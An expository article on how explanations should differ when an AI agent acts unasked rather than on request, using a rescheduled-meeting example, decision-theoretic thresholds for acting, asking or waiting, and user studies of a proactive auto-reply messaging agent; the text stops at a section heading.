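# Explaining what AI agents do unasked: how explanation needs change from reactive to proactive action

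## What is a proactive AI agent, and what is an explanation for?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to act for a person, e.g., by sending messages, editing files or changing a calendar. Most agents are reactive, meaning that they act when a user asks. A proactive agent also acts on its own initiative, and may have finished before the user knows that anything needed doing. A user who requests an action expects it and has some idea why it is happening, but a user who did not request it depends on some form of explanation to learn of the action and the reason for it.

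The matter became practical for ordinary users in 2026, when large companies released always-on assistants. *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026) reported in late October that Meta's assistant Muse still topped the App Store six weeks after its launch. By then OpenAI had announced dots, agents that monitor ongoing work and suggest or complete the next steps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026).

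### Reactive and proactive action

Suppose Ruth has a meeting with her colleague Omar at three o'clock on Thursday. She tells her assistant to move it to Friday at ten, and the assistant changes the calendar and sends Omar a new invitation. This is a reactive action, because Ruth requested it. Suppose instead that she tells the assistant nothing, but her airline emails her that her Thursday flight will now land at half past three. The assistant processes the email, detects the clash, makes the same calendar change and sends Omar the same invitation. This is a proactive action, because Ruth didn't request it. The airline's email is the trigger, the event that led the agent to act at that moment. Omar is an affected person, someone the action reaches who is not the user.

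Definitions in the literature are similar. *Proactive Computing* (Lee, 2026), a survey of the field, describes systems that infer a user's context, anticipate needs or risks, and start delivering information or acting without an explicit request. Lee traces the term to the computer scientist David Tennenhouse, who wanted systems that "anticipate our needs and take action on our behalf". The survey also distinguishes proactive systems from context-aware systems, which adapt to the present situation, as when a phone silences itself during a meeting, and from predictive systems, which estimate what will happen next. If Ruth's assistant only calculates that she will probably miss the meeting, it is making a prediction. It becomes proactive when it also decides whether to do anything about it. The action can be wrong even when the prediction is right, since Ruth may have planned to join by phone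 from the airport.

People often use "proactive" more loosely, for simple reminders and recommendations, as Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) complain in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*. They add that most methods for designing and evaluating proactive systems are carried over from reactive ones. Proactivity is also confused with autonomy. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, use autonomy for the ability to act without supervision, and proactivity for deciding whether and when to act without a prompt. A coding agent that works all night on a bug a developer assigned to it is highly autonomous but entirely reactive, while an assistant that only alerts a user to a late flight is proactive but has hardly any autonomy. Even that assistant needs a little autonomy, and Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*,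 a study of assistants in cars, accordingly treat proactivity as a layer of initiative on top of autonomy.

How might an agent settle whether to act? Bui and Evangelopoulos write the decision as a formula, building on principles that the researcher Eric Horvitz published in 1999. The agent should choose the action *a* with the highest value of

*E*[*U*(*o*)] − *C*(*s*, *a*)

Here *o* is the outcome the user sees, *U* is how useful that outcome is to this user, *E* marks an expected value (the agent cannot be sure of the outcome), *s* is the user's present state, and *C* is the cost of interrupting the user now. In their version for programmers, the agent can notify, ask a question, draft something or stay silent, and it should stay silent when no other option is worth the interruption. If Ruth is giving a presentation when the airline's email arrives, *C* is high, and the agent should delay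 a notification she would have welcomed an hour earlier. The agent's reasons for an unasked action therefore include estimates about the user as well as facts about flights.

The formula describes an ideal. When Bui and Evangelopoulos compared the public documentation of five deployed coding agents in May 2026, they found none that clearly described calculating the cost of an interruption or treating silence as an explicit option. They placed four of the five at a middle level called "scheduled", where the agent runs at set times or when a predefined event occurs. Such agents are borderline cases under the definition. If Ruth once wrote a rule telling her assistant to move meetings whenever a flight is late, nobody asked for anything on Thursday, but she did ask in advance, and an explanation can point to her rule.

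### Levels of initiative

The agent has several options between doing nothing and moving the meeting, and engineers have long graded such options on scales. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control underwater vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. The table paraphrases the scale's ten levels as *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reproduces them, and applies each to Ruth's meeting.

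| Level | What the computer does | Ruth's meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Ruth spots the clash and moves the meeting herself |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The assistant lists every free slot |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists three slots |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It proposes Friday at ten |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | It moves the meeting once Ruth agrees |
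| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | It moves the meeting in ten minutes unless Ruth objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It moves the meeting and tells Ruth |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | It moves the meeting and tells Ruth if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | It moves the meeting and may or may not tell Ruth |
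| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | It moves the meeting; Ruth hears of it from Omar |

From level 7 upward the computer always acts, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards. The grading of control thus took into account the information given to the person from early on.

The scale leaves out who started the exchange. Ruth could ask her assistant when else she might see Omar and get a list (level 2) or a single proposal (level 4) in reply. Kraus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Trust in Proactive Conversational Assistants*, adapted the idea to initiative and reduced it to four steps: none, notification, suggestion and intervention. They built all four into a humanoid robot that helped people plan do-it-yourself projects, such as a wooden nesting box. At "none", the robot waited for a request. With a notification, it offered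 help that the person could ignore. With a suggestion, it recommended a particular tool and gave a reason, for the person to accept or reject. With an intervention, it made the choice itself and announced, for example, "I have chosen the solution with the cordless screwdriver", adding that this was the quickest way.

An agent can stay silent, notify, suggest or ask, or act. Its initiative level is how far along that scale it may go without a request. In Ruth's case, the agent could send no message, tell her that her flight clashes with the meeting, propose moving the meeting to Friday, or move it.

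Other researchers divide the scale differently. *ProactEgoMem* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that process video from the wearer's point of view, tests only notification and intervention. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, distinguish preparing, suggesting and executing, where preparing means gathering material without showing it to the user or applying any change. An agent can therefore be working even when the user sees nothing; Ruth's assistant might already have compared her calendar with Omar's. Zepf and colleagues, who see no consensus on the right set of levels, held a workshop with six experts and arrived at five levels, including a separate one for actions that go ahead unless the user vetoes them.

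They then asked 126 people how much autonomy they wanted a car to have for 14 functions, on a scale from 0 (the user does it alone) to 4 (the system does it). Most functions averaged between 1 and 2, but providing a weather update averaged 2.77 and starting a movie 0.53. People evidently wanted different levels for different functions, so it makes more sense to speak of the initiative level of a kind of action than of an assistant.

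Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to the ten-level scale because it places human control at one end and automation at the other, so a designer seems able to increase one only by reducing the other. He puts them on separate axes and argues that good design can provide a high degree of both, as with surgical robots that let surgeons make more precise incisions. The objection also applies to initiative. An assistant that moves the meeting at once, shows Ruth the change and lets her reverse it may leave her with more real control than one that asks for approval so often that she stops reading the requests.

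### Choices inside a requested task

Even a request leaves some decisions to the assistant. If Ruth says only "move my meeting with Omar", the assistant still has to pick a new time, decide whether to keep the room, and word the message to Omar. Each of these is an unasked choice, meaning a decision within a requested task that the request did not specify.

*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) formalizes the difference by grading proactivity according to how much information a robot lacks. A reactive robot has both the goal, *g*, and how the person will pursue it. A collaborating robot has only the goal, and acts on *g*, the present state *s* and the history *ξ*, which the paper writes as π(*g*, *s*, *ξ*). When a robot assists unprompted, this becomes π(*s*, *ξ*), because nobody has supplied a goal and the robot has to infer one.

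Products can also treat the two separately. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how well personal agents remember their users' preferences about interaction, has one setting for which drafts, record changes and outgoing messages an agent may complete before getting approval. Another setting covers "proactive outreach", meaning whether a later event should lead the agent to contact the user when no request is active. Someone might reasonably want an agent to do a lot before getting approval but never to contact them unprompted.

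Requested and proactive actions call for different explanations because the user starts out knowing different things. If Ruth asked for the meeting to be moved, she may ask "why Friday?", but she knows why it moved. After a proactive action, she may first want to know why the assistant changed the meeting at all. The distinction is less clear for broad requests. If Ruth had told the assistant to "keep Thursday manageable", her request would cover moving Omar's meeting, so the move would count as an unasked choice, but she would have had little warning of this particular change.

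### What an explanation is for

ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, starts from a dictionary definition of an explanation as the details or reasons that someone gives to make something clear. For AI agents, a narrower definition is more useful: an account that lets a person understand why a system acted, or did not act, as it did. It need not expose the mathematics of the model. Zepf and colleagues cite earlier work by Henriette Cramer, which says that users need to understand a system well enough to assess its competence and give it useful feedback. This requires considerably less than full knowledge of how the system works.

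The message "Your flight now lands at 3:30, so I moved Omar to Friday at ten" helps Ruth understand what happened. She can judge the change by opening the airline's email and checking that it concerns the right flight. If she had meant to phone in from the airport, she can correct it by moving the meeting back and telling the assistant to ask next time. She can also predict that another late flight may have a similar effect. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) stresses that an explanation helps a user to contest or reverse an action, and to give more precise instructions in future. Similarly, *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review, describes a study in which people wanted explanations from autonomous vehicles partly so that they could influence the car, e.g., by telling it that a pedestrian was not going to cross.

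People predict what a system will do using a mental model, their working idea of how it behaves and why. If Ruth believes that her assistant changes the calendar only when she tells it to, Thursday's change will surprise her. *Uncommon ground*, a paper on explanation in repeated interactions, argues that non-expert users of household robots probably ask for explanations because the robot's behaviour surprised them. An explanation can then correct the user's mental model as well as account for the incident.

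One incident may be a poor guide to the assistant's other actions, however. Researchers distinguish local explanations, which account for a single decision, from global explanations, which describe how a system works overall. The message about the flight is a local explanation. Ruth might conclude from it that the assistant monitors her travel bookings, or that it scans all her mail and resolves any clash it finds. Both ideas fit what happened on Thursday, but they would lead her to expect different things when a client writes to propose a new time. She would learn from a global explanation that the assistant checks travel emails, may move meetings with colleagues, and always asks before moving one with a client. But that description alone would not explain why Omar's meeting moved.

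A good mental model also supports calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable the system is. According to Kraus and colleagues, people who trust too little may abandon a useful device, as they do with fire detectors that raise too many false alarms, while people who trust too much rely on a system for things it does badly. If Ruth's assistant handles internal meetings well and client meetings poorly, calibrated trust means leaving the internal meetings to it and checking what it does with the client ones. More trust is therefore not always better, and *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) cites earlier findings that explanations can increase trust or reliance without helping users verify what a system did.

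### Two meanings of "proactive explanation"

*Explanation to Avert Surprise* (Gervasio, Myers and colleagues, 2018) uses "proactive explanation" for an explanation that an agent offers before anyone asks, to head off a surprise, and "reactive explanation" for one that answers a user's question. The adjective describes how the explanation came about, regardless of what prompted the action. A literature search for "proactive explanation" will mostly find something other than explanations of proactive actions, so "unprompted explanation" is a clearer name for one that an agent offers before anyone asks.

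Whether a user requested an action is independent of whether they requested an explanation for it. Ruth may ask the assistant to move the meeting, and it may volunteer that it chose Friday because Omar is away on Wednesday. This is an unprompted explanation of a reactive action. The assistant may also move the meeting unasked and explain why only when she asks. In the experiment by Kraus and colleagues, the robot both acted and explained unprompted, giving a reason whenever it made an unrequested suggestion or choice.

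This ambiguity matters when interpreting evidence. LeMasurier (2024), for instance, reports that people trusted a "proactive" robot system more than a "reactive" one. But the proactive system predicted and explained failures in advance, while the reactive system explained them after they occurred. The result is relevant to when a robot should report trouble with its task, but it does not show how people respond when a robot takes on a task nobody gave it.

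## What must be explained when nobody asked for the action?

When Ruth tells her assistant to move Thursday's meeting, she gives it a goal (a new time with Omar), a moment to act (now) and permission to change that entry in her calendar. She also expects a change, so she will probably check whether the new time suits her. When the assistant moves the meeting unasked, it has to settle all three without her, and she has no particular reason to open her calendar.

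An explanation of the proactive move therefore has to cover things Ruth would have known if she had requested it, because she would have decided them herself. The table lists seven, with what she would know about each after making a request.

| What Ruth may need to know | If she requested the move | If nobody requested it |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant noticed | Her own request | The airline's email, which she may not have read |
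| Which goal it inferred | She stated the goal | That she wants to meet Omar in person |
| Why it acted now | She has just asked | The email has just arrived |
| By what authority | Her request covers this meeting | A setting or earlier instruction, if there is one |
| Why it did not ask or wait | This seldom comes up unless the request was ambiguous | Perhaps she was in the air and Omar was about to set out |
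| What it changed | She knows to look at the meeting, but may miss side effects | She may know of no change at all |
| How to reverse it | How to restore the old time | The same, and how to prevent a repeat |

Requested actions need some explanation too, for example if the assistant also gave up the meeting room. But when Ruth has asked for an action, she at least knows that something has happened and roughly where to look.

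*Proactive Service Agents*, a technical survey by Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), gives a similar list. It counts an intervention as proactive if the system introduces something that the user's instruction did not entail, such as an opportunity to help, a time to act, a subgoal, a search for information or a commitment to some outside action. Ruth decided none of these, so the assistant can't assume that she knows about them. The search for information is easy to forget to explain. To find the clash and a new slot, the assistant may have searched her inbox and Omar's calendar, and Ruth might object to that even if she likes the result.

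In Tang and colleagues' model, the agent keeps a ledger of what the user has authorized, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified act of consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal can alter it. If Ruth has accepted the last five changes to her calendar, the assistant has good evidence that she will accept a sixth, but it still has no permission to make one. "You usually accept these" would explain why the assistant expected her to accept the change, but not whether it was authorized to make it.

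Two other works support particular rows of the table. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, recommends letting users inspect which cue changed the device's policy on intervening and switch off that line of inference. *Agentic Business Process Management* (2026), a research manifesto, recommends that explanations indicate what corrective action the person could take. These are only recommendations, however, and the table as a whole rests on reasoning about what a request settles. Few studies have compared the questions people ask about an action they requested with the questions they ask about the same action when they didn't request it, although *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* notes that researchers have worked with users to design explanations for a proactive messaging agent.

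### Why act rather than not?

When what needs explaining changes, the form of the user's question changes too. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive. People usually want to know why P happened rather than Q, even if they never mention Q. Philosophers call P the fact and Q the foil, which is usually whatever the person expected to happen.

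A request narrows the range of foils, the alternatives someone has in mind when asking why. After a request, "why Friday?" probably means "why Friday rather than some other day?" If Ruth asked for nothing, she expected her calendar to stay as it was, so her question becomes "why act rather than not?"

The question "Why did the assistant act rather than not?" is still too broad to answer well. Miller cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's warning that explaining why P happened rather than not-P amounts to listing every cause of P. In Ruth's case, "not moving the meeting" covers staying silent, telling her about the clash, asking whether to move it, waiting until she lands, and turning the meeting into a phone call. The assistant has to work out which of these she has in mind, because the answer is different for each.

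"Your flight now lands at half past three" explains why the assistant changed Ruth's calendar rather than leaving it alone, but not why it did so without asking her, because a late flight was just as good a reason to ask. To explain why it didn't ask, the assistant has to cite something that favoured acting over asking, such as Ruth being offline and Omar being about to leave for the meeting. Focusing on this choice also makes the explanation shorter, because the assistant can leave out everything that would have been equally true if it had asked, including how it reads airline emails and how it found the free slot.

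"Why now?" contrasts two times. Miller cites the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who distinguish questions about why an object has one property at one time and a different property at another. At eleven, Ruth's meeting was still set for Thursday, and by noon the assistant had moved it to Friday, so a good answer gives something that changed in between. If the airline's email came at half past eleven, it is enough to explain the timing. If it came at eight, Ruth will reasonably wonder why the assistant didn't act sooner, and the answer may be that it was waiting for the airline to confirm the delay.

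Users often type only "why did you do that?", and the agent has to infer the foil. An agent that explains unprompted has to infer it without even a question. It helps a little that the user didn't request the action, because the agent can at least assume they expected no change. Miller also finds that people rarely want a complete account and are content with one or two well-chosen causes. The table therefore lists things a user may ask about, and a message that covered all seven would usually be a bad one.

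### Explaining an action by its purpose

The action's purpose may be one of those well-chosen causes. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) studied how people explain what a car does. They first showed 54 people short animations of a blue car in traffic. Each person watched seven of the 14 animations. In one, the car slows before a right turn because a building blocks the view, then stops for pedestrians. Half the participants read that the car was self-driving, and the other half read only that it was a car.

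Participants learned where the car was heading and wrote four texts about each scene. One was a plain description, and the others were teleological (why the car took these actions rather than others to reach its goal), mechanistic (what influenced the car) and counterfactual (what would have to change in the scene for the car to act differently). A separate group of 382 people then rated the 986 texts that were more than descriptions on how much each one referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions, how many causes it mentioned, and how satisfying, complete and detailed it was.

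People gave higher ratings to explanations that referred more to purpose. In the researchers' statistical models, purpose was the best predictor, among the features measured, of both an explanation's quality and its usefulness for judging when to trust the car. Writers also mentioned purpose when nobody had asked them to. Of the 361 plain descriptions, 138 (38%) contained phrases such as "in order to". It made no significant difference whether the writers thought a person or a computer was driving.

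The study gives less support to explaining purpose alone. Answers to the mechanistic prompt scored as well as answers to the teleological one, and both scored only slightly higher than the counterfactual answers. Considered separately, references to the road layout or traffic laws correlated with satisfaction about as strongly as references to purpose (0.32 and 0.31). The teleological prompt was also contrastive, since it mentioned "different actions", and 73% of the rated texts combined at least two kinds of explanation. The results therefore favour an explanation that gives both the circumstances and the aim, such as "Because your flight now lands at 3:30, I moved Omar to Friday so that you can be there in person".

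Applying this to proactive agents requires extrapolation, because nobody in the study explained a trip that the car had started by itself. The blue car already had a destination, and its turns and stops were choices made on the way there. Gyevnar and colleagues also measured how good explanations seemed, and they leave open whether explaining a car's actions by their purpose helps people predict what it will do.

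There is some reason to expect that they would, because a purpose tends to stay the same when circumstances change. A driver who wants to get home will take another road if the usual one is closed. If Ruth learns that the assistant's aim was to let her attend in person, she can guess that a cancelled train would have a similar effect. She can also spot a mistake. The purpose of a proactive action is the assistant's guess about what Ruth wants, so if she had planned to phone in, she will see from the words "in person" where it guessed wrong.

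Stating the purpose of an action can also answer the contrastive question. Most counterfactual explanations change the cause, as in "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped." Gyevnar and colleagues point out that an explanation can change the action instead, as in "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians." For Ruth, this would be "If I had left the meeting on Thursday, Omar would have travelled in for nothing." This gives both a reason for acting and a comparison with doing nothing. But the researchers warn that human-sounding phrases, such as saying that a car "wanted" something, may encourage people to treat the machine as a person and overlook its designers' responsibility.

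Agents often have more than one aim. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, a summary of doctoral research, describes a "ladder" of questions a person can ask about an agent: why it took an action, why it was following the plan behind that action, and why one intention took priority over another. In her example, a car intends to change lanes and to stay safe. When another vehicle cuts in, the car brakes because safety comes first. Ruth's assistant had to weigh keeping her schedule workable against leaving her undisturbed and letting her decide. If she had made a request, she would have settled that priority herself. Montese knows of no method that answers questions about several intentions pursued at once.

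### The decision to act, ask or do nothing

Weighing aims can be written as a calculation. Horvitz described it in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, the 1999 paper on which Bui and Evangelopoulos built their formula. His example was LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to check the calendar or make an appointment. It then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or filled in an appointment for the user to edit.

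Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, given the evidence, and let *u* be the value of an outcome to the user. The expected utility of acting is

*EU*(act) = *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)

The agent makes the same calculation for asking and for doing nothing, and chooses the option with the highest result. Suppose that the designers of Ruth's assistant give the possible outcomes these values:

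| Option | Value if Ruth wants the move | Value if she does not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | *p* |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1*p* |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 | 1 − 0.6*p* |

Asking is slightly worse than acting when Ruth wants the move, because she has to stop and reply. Asking is much better than acting when she does not want it, because an unnecessary question is only a small nuisance. Doing nothing has some value even when she wants the move, because she may notice the clash and fix it herself.

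The best option changes where two expected utilities are equal. Doing nothing and asking have equal expected utility when 1 − 0.6*p* = 0.7 + 0.1*p*, so *p* is about 0.43. Asking and acting have equal expected utility when 0.7 + 0.1*p* = *p*, so *p* is about 0.78. The assistant therefore does nothing below 0.43, asks between 0.43 and 0.78, and acts above 0.78. At *p* = 0.8, acting scores 0.80, asking 0.78 and doing nothing 0.52, so the assistant moves the meeting, although acting beats asking by only 0.02.

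Now suppose the meeting is with an important client instead of Omar, and an unwanted move has a utility of −1. Horvitz's utilities run from 0 to 1, but adding 1 to every value here and halving the result would restore that range without changing any decision. The expected utility of acting becomes 2*p* − 1, which exceeds that of asking only when *p* is above about 0.89. At *p* = 0.8, acting has an expected utility of 0.60 and asking still has 0.78, so the assistant asks.

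The assistant's estimate of Ruth's wishes is the same in both cases. If she wants to know why it consulted her about the client but not about Omar, the explanation is that a mistake with the client would have been worse for her. Her late flight doesn't explain the difference.

Each part of the calculation corresponds to something Ruth may want explained. The assistant inferred a goal from what it noticed, and *p* is its estimate of the probability that she has that goal. The values for asking help explain why it did not ask, and the value of doing nothing when she wants the move helps explain why it did not wait. The value of an unwanted action depends on what the assistant changed and how easily she can reverse it.

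The values also shift with the situation, which can help explain why the assistant acted at a particular moment. Interrupting Ruth is more disruptive when she is busy, and Horvitz notes that inaction also does more harm when the user is in a hurry. If Ruth were so rushed that doing nothing was worth only 0.1 when she wanted the move, the assistant would start asking at *p* = 0.30 instead of 0.43.

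The numbers would make a poor explanation. Miller finds that people get less from probabilities than from causes, and knowing that the assistant was 80% sure would not help Ruth much. "You have rearranged every meeting that clashed with a flight this year" would help her more, because she may know that this meeting is different. Horvitz did let users adjust the numbers, by setting either the utilities or just the two thresholds. Users could also keep LookOut from acting on its own and have its icon display a red check mark whenever it would have acted. Hovering over the icon showed a summary of the intended action. Users could then learn how LookOut judged such cases before they let it act on its own.

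The rule has no term for authority, so followed literally, it would let a high enough *p* justify an action that Ruth has forbidden. Tang and colleagues solve this by treating permission as a constraint. The agent first discards every option that the user has not authorized or that carries too great a risk of severe harm, and only then compares the rest. If it lacks permission to act, it may still be able to ask for it. An explanation must likewise keep permission separate from evidence that Ruth would have agreed, because that evidence, however strong, doesn't show that anyone authorized the action.

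Tang and colleagues also count the chance to observe more and intervene later as part of the value of silence. An assistant that did not wait should therefore be able to say what would have been lost by waiting, and how that compares with what it might have learned. Similarly, a question is usually worth asking only if some answer would change what the agent does next.

Researchers have returned to Horvitz's rule for current agents. *When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's 2026 survey of always-on assistants such as smart glasses, is organized around the principle that an agent should intervene only if the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected cost of interrupting. According to An, researchers between 1999 and 2017 defined the cost of interruption rigorously but had no capable agents to apply it to, while work on agents since 2024 has dealt with that cost only piecemeal. Some systems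 estimate parts of this calculation. *PRISM*, by Fu, Tan and colleagues, presents an agent that estimates separately whether a user needs help and whether the user would accept it, and stays silent on harmless events.

The utilities are harder to obtain. In mobile health, developers can randomize when an app intervenes and measure the effect on a validated short-term outcome, but An finds no comparable outcome for general assistance. The value that an assistant assigns to Ruth's attention is therefore likely to be a designer's assumption or a by-product of training. The assistant may not calculate it at all. Horvitz observes that even a system with only fixed thresholds implies some set of utilities, so Ruth's question about why it did not ask is still fair, though the true answer may be only that a designer set the threshold there.

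### Standing instructions and vague requests

Standing instructions complicate the distinction drawn so far between actions that follow from a request and actions that do not. Suppose that in March Ruth wrote a rule for late flights that moves any clashing meeting with a colleague to the next free morning. Tang and colleagues would not call the resulting move proactive, just as they exclude a timer set by the user, because the user has already fixed both the trigger and the action, and the system does not decide whether to intervene.

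Ruth's rule gives the agent a goal, permission and a condition for acting, but Ruth isn't expecting the action as she would if she had just asked for it. On Thursday she doesn't know that the condition has been met, and she may have forgotten the rule. She needs to know that the meeting has moved, which email triggered the change and how to reverse it. If Omar left the company in May and is now a client, she may also dispute whether the rule applied.

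Vague requests make it harder to say which actions were unasked. If Ruth says "sort out Thursday", she hasn't named a meeting, and if she says "book the flight when the price looks good", she has left the timing to the assistant. Tang and colleagues count some choices within such requests as proactive, such as deciding whether to carry out an underspecified task or ask for clarification, but not choosing the wording of a message or the route of a search. Whether or not a choice counts as proactive, Ruth would need much the same explanation: what the assistant took "sort out" to mean, and why it did not check with her first.

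Both objections show that proactive actions don't always need more explanation than requested ones. But an agent still has to account for whatever the user has not already settled, by a request or an earlier instruction. A proactive action with no instruction behind it leaves every item in the table unsettled, while other actions leave only some. The kind of explanation needed also differs. When Ruth says "sort out Thursday", she expects changes and will look for them, but she may need a long explanation of how the assistant interpreted her. When the assistant follows her precise rule about flights, she needs little explanation of its interpretation, but unless it notifies her, she may turn up on Thursday to find that Omar isn't there.

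## What did users of a proactive agent want explained?

Reasoning about what a request settles can suggest what people will need explained, but not what they will actually ask. In *Co-Designing with Users the Explanations for a Proactive Auto-Response Messaging Agent*, Jain, Farzan and Lee (2023) of the University of Pittsburgh worked with people who had just spent two weeks using a proactive agent that answers phone messages. The users worked in pairs to design the agent's explanations.

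Suppose Omar texts Ruth while she is in a meeting. If the agent predicts that she won't get to the message soon, it replies in the same conversation that she may not be available. It usually adds a reason, such as that her phone is in a bag or pocket. Ruth agreed to such replies when she installed the agent, but she doesn't choose when it sends them or what reason it gives. Asking her first wouldn't help much, since the agent's purpose is to spare her from looking at her phone.

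### How the agent decides what to send

*Laila is in a Meeting* (Jain, Farzan and Lee, 2022) describes how the agent works and reports an earlier field study of it. The agent considers only messages that start a new conversation, meaning that the contact sent nothing in the five minutes before. It predicts whether the owner will attend to the message within 7.2 minutes, a cut-off the researchers took from earlier studies of messaging. Dismissing the notification counts as attending, so "unavailable" means only that the owner will probably not attend to the message in that time, even to dismiss it.

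The prediction uses 58 features, or measured inputs. Some record the time since an event, such as the owner last unlocking the screen. Others record the state of the phone and its surroundings, including the ringer mode, light, background noise, calendar entries, and places the owner has labelled as home or work. The agent does not process the text of messages.

A machine-learning method called XGBoost turns these inputs into a prediction. It combines many small decision trees, each a short series of tests, such as whether the calendar shows an event and whether the owner unlocked the phone in the last ten minutes. Each tree produces a number that raises or lowers a total score. XGBoost builds the trees one after another, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones. The system keeps a separate model for each owner and retrains it daily on all the data collected from that person.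 A dark room might therefore count as a sign of unavailability for Ruth but not for Omar, and its weight for Ruth might change within a week.

A total from many trees doesn't come with a reason attached. The agent therefore uses a second method, SHAP, to divide each prediction among the features:

score = *φ*₀ + *φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + … + *φ*₅₈

Here *φ*₀ is the model's average score, and every other *φ* is the amount by which one feature moved this prediction away from the average. These amounts are Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its members. In effect, SHAP adds the features one at a time, measures how much the score changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

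For example, suppose that a higher score means "unavailable" and that Ruth's model has only two features. A meeting in her calendar alone raises the score by 1.0, and a recently unlocked phone alone lowers it by 0.6. Together they raise it by 0.8, because Ruth often glances at her phone in meetings without reading her messages. If the meeting is added first, it contributes 1.0 and the phone −0.2. If the phone is added first, it contributes −0.6 and the meeting 1.4. The averages are 1.2 for the meeting and −0.4 for the phone, which again add up to 0.8. The agent can then cite the meeting as its reason. One real prediction in the field study had a similar pattern, with a calendar event pushing it most strongly towards unavailability, and bright light and a recently unlocked phone pushing it the other way.

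However, the software does not always tell the contact the strongest factor. In the 2022 version, it drafts up to seven replies. One gives no reason, three cite the first-, second- or third-ranked feature alone, and three combine several features. The software then picks one at random. If Ruth asked why the agent told Omar about her dark room rather than her meeting, a faithful explanation, one that names the factors that produced the action, would have to mention chance.

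### What happened when people used it

In the field study, 12 people used the agent in late 2020, and it sent 310 replies on their behalf. Its predictions were right 70% of the time. It missed 55% of the cases in which the owner was unavailable. When the owner was available, the model alone would have replied 21% of the time, but filters, such as a delay that gave owners a chance to answer first, reduced this to 3%. All 12 participants still reported unwanted replies, while only four reported missing ones. Jain and colleagues conclude that most participants were more sensitive to the agent acting when it shouldn't than to its failing to act.

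About half the participants used their phones more with the agent than without it, mostly because they didn't understand it. One suspected that leaving the phone alone would trigger a reply and kept checking it to prevent one. Another wanted the agent to answer and opened the messaging app after about five minutes to see whether it had. Opening the app meant attending to the message, which could stop the reply and gave the model another example of the owner being available. Without an explanation, the participant couldn't know that checking made the agent less likely to act.

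In the 2023 study, Jain and colleagues set out to find which explanations might have prevented this. They recruited 17 people and analysed data from 14, aged 19 to 63, after three dropped out with technical problems. Participants received a short briefing about the agent, which left out the machine learning, and installed it on their own phones. The agent only collected data in the first week and began to reply in the second. Participants could note down anything that puzzled them.

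The researchers then matched strangers into seven pairs, based on availability, for 90-minute video sessions with a shared digital whiteboard. Each pair had an hour to sketch how the agent should explain why it had sent a reply and why it had shared certain information in it. A researcher stayed on the call with camera and microphone off. The researchers had planned a third task on data collection and permissions, but dropped it when two pilot participants raised privacy during the other tasks anyway.

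The researchers chose the two "why" questions, so participants' discussion of them is weak evidence of how often people would ask them unprompted. How participants interpreted the questions, and what they raised beyond them, is more informative.

### What the participants asked

One participant understood the reason stated in a reply but not "why it chose to send it because of that". The agent had reported a fact about the phone, and the participant wanted to know how that fact made it decide to reply. Ruth would have the same question if her calendar assistant told her only that her flight was late.

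Six of the seven pairs were curious about how the agent chose what information to share. One participant, who usually answered close contacts within five or six minutes, asked why the agent had described them as "not receptive to communication". The wording was part of the problem, because the researchers had decided what the phrase meant when they wrote the agent's templates, but participants understood "communication" differently. One pair wondered whether checking texts but not Facebook would count.

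Participants also asked why the agent had done nothing. One had labelled a workplace in the app and expected it to send replies from there, but it sent none. This participant wondered why the app needed location data at all, and called it "kind of shady". Another couldn't work out why some friends and family received replies while others didn't. The lack of replies thus raised doubts about the agent's motives as well as its competence. The researchers may have invited some of these questions, since they describe the first task in their results section as asking why the agent did or did not reply. Even so, participants had plenty to say about the times it didn't reply, and *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* notes that researchers still know little about how users understand a proactive system's decisions not to act.

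Many questions were about the participants' own part in what happened. One was whether the agent would still reply while the participant was doing something else on the phone. Another was whether the phone had to be left untouched for an hour, two hours or a day before a reply went out. To answer such questions, the software would need to give people a rule for predicting what the agent will do. Such a rule is hard to get from a personal XGBoost model because the effect of an idle hour depends on the other features. It may be decisive during a meeting and irrelevant on a Sunday morning. The SHAP values for yesterday's reply don't show how long the phone must be idle either. To find out, the software would have to run the model again with different idle times and report where the prediction changed.

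Two participants lowered the delay setting, hoping to get more replies, but saw little difference. The field study suggests this was because the delay only gives owners time to answer before a reply goes out, so it has no effect when the model predicts that they are available. These participants needed an explanation of the setting, which even a detailed account of an individual reply would not have given them.

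### Wrong guesses about the agent

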